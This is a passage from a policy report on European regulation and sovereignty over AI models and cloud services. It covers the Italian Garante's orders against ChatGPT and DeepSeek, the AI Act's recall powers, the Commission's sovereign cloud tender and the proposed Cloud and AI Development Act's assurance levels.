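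OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy about a day later. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. During those four weeks, Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, or use Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing blocks increased.

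The Garante moved just as fast against DeepSeek but achieved less. On 28 January 2025 it asked the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot what data they collected and where they stored it. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. People who had already installed the app could generally keep using it, and the website stayed reachable for many. The order also did not affect DeepSeek's published weights, which anyone in Italy could still download or use through another company's servers.

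OpenAI wanted European customers and could expect to pay a European fine. DeepSeek had no staff or machines in Italy, so the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, had little to act against except the app stores. A year later, Italy's competition authority got DeepSeek to accept binding commitments, but these only required it to warn users more clearly that the model could be wrong.

Article 58 applies to a model only when it processes personal data. A benefits ministry's use would be covered, because every claim contains such data. The national authority keeps its power over public bodies. It has less power over a commercial service whose supplier has its European headquarters elsewhere in the EU, because the regulator in that country takes the lead. Since OpenAI moved its European business under an Irish company in 2024, the Garante could repeat its 2023 order on its own only in an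 urgent case, and for no more than three months.

### The AI Act's powers over models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers the models themselves, whether or not they process personal data. Its strongest powers concern general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) records that the Commission could use these powers from 2 August 2026, through its AI Office. It can:

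1. require a supplier to hand over information and documents;
2. evaluate a model, and demand access to it through an online interface or other technical means, including source code;
3. require the supplier to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Withdrawal stops new supply, while a recall is meant to take copies already in use out of service. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a supplier with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The powers apply wherever the supplier has its headquarters, and the Commission can fine a company merely for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

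The second power gives the EU a legal right to test a closed model, which Britain's AI Security Institute lacked when it began. But the Act does not mention weights by name, and a supplier could argue that access through an online interface is enough. American law could also obstruct testing. An order like the one of June 2026, which barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, would cover the Commission's own testers.

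The Commission does not appear to have announced any formal use of these powers by early December 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says officials prefer to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with suppliers and turn to formal powers if talks fail. Starting with talks is a sensible way to get faults fixed, but it leaves outsiders with no example of how quickly the Commission could force a model off the market. The AI Office may also be short of staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

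The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, left the powers over general-purpose models in place but delayed other rules that matter more to a benefits ministry. The Act classes a system that helps decide who receives public benefits as "high-risk". Its supplier must design it so that a person can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, and an organisation that uses it must suspend it if it finds a serious risk. These rules were due to apply from August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, so the delay does not affect the disconnected clouds that armed forces buy for those purposes.

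### What a local operator adds to an order

Suppose the Commission finds that a model leaks claimants' records and orders a recall, but the American supplier refuses. If the ministry uses the model over the internet, the Commission can fine the supplier and try to collect the money from its European business. A national authority can tell the ministry to stop sending claims, but no one in Europe controls the machines that run the model.

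Using a local operator puts those machines and the people who run them under the jurisdiction of European courts. An authority can order the operator's managers to stop the model, send inspectors into the data centre and, if necessary, have the power cut. It can also seize the logs to try to find out whose records leaked. The operator can take its own evidence to the European Commission, whose *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a dedicated channel for companies that build on a general-purpose model to report its supplier.

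The Commission, not the host state, still has the power to order a model recalled. A German minister who wanted a general-purpose model withdrawn across the EU would have to persuade the Commission. The minister could get it stopped sooner on German machines, under data protection law or a clause in the operator's contract. Such a clause could apply even without a breach, unlike the one in TikTok's draft agreement.

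An order to the operator does not affect the supplier's own copy of the weights, other customers' copies or the next version in training. It also cannot fix the model. If the leak comes from the model's training, the operator may have to wait for the supplier to correct it, and a European judge has no practical way to make engineers in California do that work. European law is much better at stopping a service than at keeping one running. No European court could restore a service that the US government had forbidden the supplier to provide, although it might award damages later.

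### How Google's technology won part of a sovereign tender

Public bodies can avoid some of these problems when they choose a supplier. The Commission's tender of April 2026 was an early test of how strictly a public buyer would choose. It used two measures. The SEAL level worked as a threshold, and a separate score then ranked the bidders that had passed, according to the European Commission's guidance. Bidders answered more than 40 questions under eight headings:

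- strategy, including ownership and finance;
- law and jurisdiction;
- data and AI;
- daily operation;
- the supply chain;
- technology, including openness;
- security;
- environmental sustainability.

Officials asked 19 of the questions separately about each technical layer, so that a European company could not hide a foreign component under its own brand. They relied on the bidders' declarations, which took a lot of work to check.

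The European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) names the four winners. Three develop their own technology and reached SEAL-3: the German company STACKIT, the French company Scaleway, and a partnership of Post Telecom, OVHcloud and CleverCloud. The fourth, a partnership led by the Belgian telephone company Proximus, runs partly on Google's technology and reached SEAL-2, the minimum level. It uses services from S3NS, Clarence and the French AI developer Mistral.

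That was possible because, under the guidance, a SEAL-2 provider need only be independent in its organisation, "not in its technical choices". S3NS fits this description, since Thales controls the company but Google decides how the software develops. SEAL-3 requires the provider to have a say in the software's development plans, or at least access to them, and requires that member states not be exposed to foreign export controls. S3NS could hardly promise to prevent that exposure, because an American order could stop Google's updates.

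The Commission concluded that foreign technology can meet its minimum when European companies operate it under strict conditions. That seems right for a buyer mainly worried about access to its data. The Commission's description of SEAL-3 services as immune from supply disruption by non-EU companies is less convincing, since it concedes in its own guidance that Europe depends on others for chips. A SEAL-3 provider could lose its supply of new processors even if nobody could take away its software.

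### The Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the Anthropic order, the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which would apply a similar scheme to public buyers across the EU. The Act cites a fall in European providers' share of the EU cloud market from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022. Three foreign companies now hold over 70 per cent.

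The bill defines four "Union assurance levels". A provider can declare for itself that it meets level 1, though a national authority normally checks the evidence. For the higher levels, it must pay for an independent audit and have the result reviewed every year. The conditions come from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The last column is an estimate.

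| Level | Main conditions | Who could probably reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider, machines and customer data in the EU | European subsidiaries of American companies |
| 2 | Staff and support in the EU too; a foreign owner must be unable to reach data, disrupt the service or impose its country's sanctions | Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, if it could prove all this |
| 3 | European control, and staff who are EU citizens | S3NS, Bleu and Delos, if their suppliers' help does not disqualify them |
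| 4 | European control of how the software develops | No cloud built on Google's or Microsoft's code |

Even level 1 would probably exclude Chinese-controlled clouds. It requires a foreign-controlled provider to guarantee that its home country does not make it report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has required such reports since 2021.

A trustee that licenses American software would most likely aim for level 3. The bill allows foreign software there if the provider blocks remote features that could disrupt the service, has the security-relevant parts of the source code audited and keeps a written plan for moving to an alternative. But technical support must come from people living in the EU and from companies that no foreign country or company controls. S3NS still sends some difficult changes back to Google. If auditors counted that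 as support, S3NS could drop to level 2, where support only has to take place within the EU. If they counted it as ordinary software development, S3NS could stay at level 3.

A provider with foreign subsidiaries must also keep them legally, technically and organisationally separate. For Delos, this condition addresses the risk that American prosecutors might try to reach German data through its owner, SAP, which has a large American business. An auditor would have to decide how much of the SAP group the condition covers.

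The criteria set no minimum time that a service must be able to keep running on its own, and they exclude hardware. They also fit AI models poorly. A trustee that passed claims to a model in the United States would normally fail even level 1, because customer data must stay in the EU unless the public body asks otherwise. But a trustee with sealed weights in Frankfurt might reach level 3, even though it could neither examine the model nor restart it without the supplier's key. The bill defines software in terms of computer code, which may not include weights. At level 2 and above, the criteria do forbid using customers' data to train foreign AI systems.

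Each member state would have a year after the law took effect to decide which public activities need level 2, 3 or 4. An activity needs one of these levels if it contributes to "the preservation of public order" in a listed sector, such as health or energy, or in an area such as defence or policing. A government that thought unpaid benefits would cause unrest could put its benefits ministry at level 3. Otherwise the ministry would need only level 1, and an American company could keep running its cloud.

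If a state found that a service fell short, it would have to switch to another within 12 months. Google says S3NS could run without it for the same length of time. Buyers could also claim an exemption if no adequate recognised service existed or if complying would cost too much. Ministries that want the most capable models might often claim that no adequate service exists, since the leading models are American.

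The bill is still some way from becoming law, because Parliament and the member states have to agree on a text. Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026) reports that the European Parliament presented a report on the bill on 11 November. The European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated a week later, lists it as legislation in progress. If the law took effect at the end of 2027, states would have until the end of 2028 to finish their first assessments, and the resulting moves could last until the end of 2029.

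### Too weak or too protectionist

Critics in Europe think the bill would change too little. Cristina Caffarra, who heads the EuroStack Industry Initiative, a campaign for European technology, called the whole package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under pressure from Washington. Nolan reports that only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would carry a strong European standard, leaving the rest open to all suppliers. In Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion expect the bill to preserve the status quo, partly because the public-order test is so hard to meet.

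EuroStack's objection has merit, although it speaks for companies that would gain from stricter rules. A provider survives a cut-off only if it has enough customers to pay for engineers and spare capacity, and SAP's difficulty in finding buyers for Delos suggests that those customers are hard to find. If most public contracts stay at level 1, European operators may never grow large enough to take over in a crisis.

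American critics call such measures protectionism. The European Parliament's researchers found that some stakeholders, mostly from outside the EU, consider the bill discriminatory. The clearest support for this charge is a separate rule on "Union added value", which would require public buyers to give credit for European research, components and software when they buy innovative cloud services and AI. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) notes that this credit could count for up to 15 points out of 120. The rule is in effect an industrial subsidy, because a European-made server does not make it any harder for an American court to obtain a ministry's data.

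The ownership rules have a better security justification. An American parent must obey American orders, but a company that Thales controls does not have to obey Google. Chavez replies that ownership gives limited protection, because a European-owned company may still depend on American technology. This is largely right for long cut-offs, but an independent operator helps more in the first months than Chavez allows. S3NS's staff could keep a service running after an order that would close an American-run cloud the same day.

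### Terms that would bind Washington

Chavez's own remedy is for the United States to limit its powers over allies and trusted partners, as long as those partners keep reciprocal security commitments. The protection would cover systems of public importance, not every account. For cut-offs he proposes that:

- the government may act only on specific grounds, such as sanctions evasion, diversion of technology to banned users, prohibited military or intelligence use, a serious security breach or the theft of model weights;
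- it must normally give notice, name the law it is using and allow time to fix the problem, with a faster track for real emergencies;
- it must try lesser steps first, such as slowing the service or a supervised handover, and AI systems that essential public services rely on must keep running throughout;
- if it restricts a whole model, it must justify the breadth and choose the narrowest form that works.

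In criminal investigations, American prosecutors would normally approach a foreign ministry directly instead of its cloud provider. Chavez would also write the existing safeguards on foreign-intelligence surveillance into law.

The last item on the list would probably have made the most difference in June 2026. Officials could have skipped the notice by calling the weakness in Fable 5 a security emergency, but they would have found it much harder to explain why every foreign national, including staff of allied governments, had to lose access. The terms might have done little for the International Criminal Court, which is not a state and whose arrest warrants prompted the sanctions. Chavez does not say whether an international court in an allied country would count as a partner.

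Allies have shown interest in such a deal. After the June order, G7 leaders reportedly discussed a trusted-partner channel that would restore access for vetted governments and companies, and EU officials later asked for something similar. Chavez takes this as a sign that allies want dependable access more than they want to leave American technology. They may want both, since a state can ask for access now while it builds an alternative for the next decade.

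The United Arab Emirates already has a narrower assurance. A 2024 agreement between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 set security terms for both companies, and a later partnership between the American and Emirati governments added standards, audits and joint oversight. The Trump administration promised the Emirates continued access to American chips as long as they keep to those terms, and in spring 2026 officials called the promise "ironclad". The promise covers chip supply, but it is not a law and does not generally rule out cutting off models or cloud services. Chavez would start with similar deals under the American AI Exports Program, which supports sales of American AI abroad, and later write the terms into law.

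The statute matters because the powers to cut off a customer or demand data rest on laws that only Congress can repeal, while a president can withdraw a promise in a day. President Biden's 2023 order on AI told leading developers to share safety-test results with the government, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A ministry that installs a system for 12 years will use it through about three presidential terms. If the chance of revocation were 20 per cent in each term, the promise would have about an even chance of lasting all 12 years. Repealing a statute takes a majority in both houses of Congress and normally the president's signature, so the ministry would probably see the change coming. A supplier could also ask a court to enforce a statute, whereas a judge would have little reason to enforce a political assurance.

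A public promise still has some value. Breaking an "ironclad" commitment without a strong reason would make other buyers doubt American suppliers, which might make a president hesitate. A statute can also go unenforced, as when Trump repeatedly put off enforcing the TikTok ban Congress had passed. The most durable assurance is to give up the ability to interfere. The United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000, and in 2007 it decided to build its next satellites without the ability to do so. For AI, the closest equivalent is a readable copy of the model on the customer's machines, but suppliers have good reasons not to provide one.

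Under the European bill, the form of an American commitment would matter. The Commission could let companies from an "associated" country apply for level 3 despite their foreign ownership, but only if that country has "no measures in place" to make a provider disrupt its service or enforce sanctions that European law does not recognise. The United States has such measures now, and they would remain in place if a president merely promised not to use them. Even Chavez's statute would keep them for a few narrow purposes, so on a strict reading American-owned clouds would remain ineligible for level 3 unless Parliament and the member states relaxed the condition.
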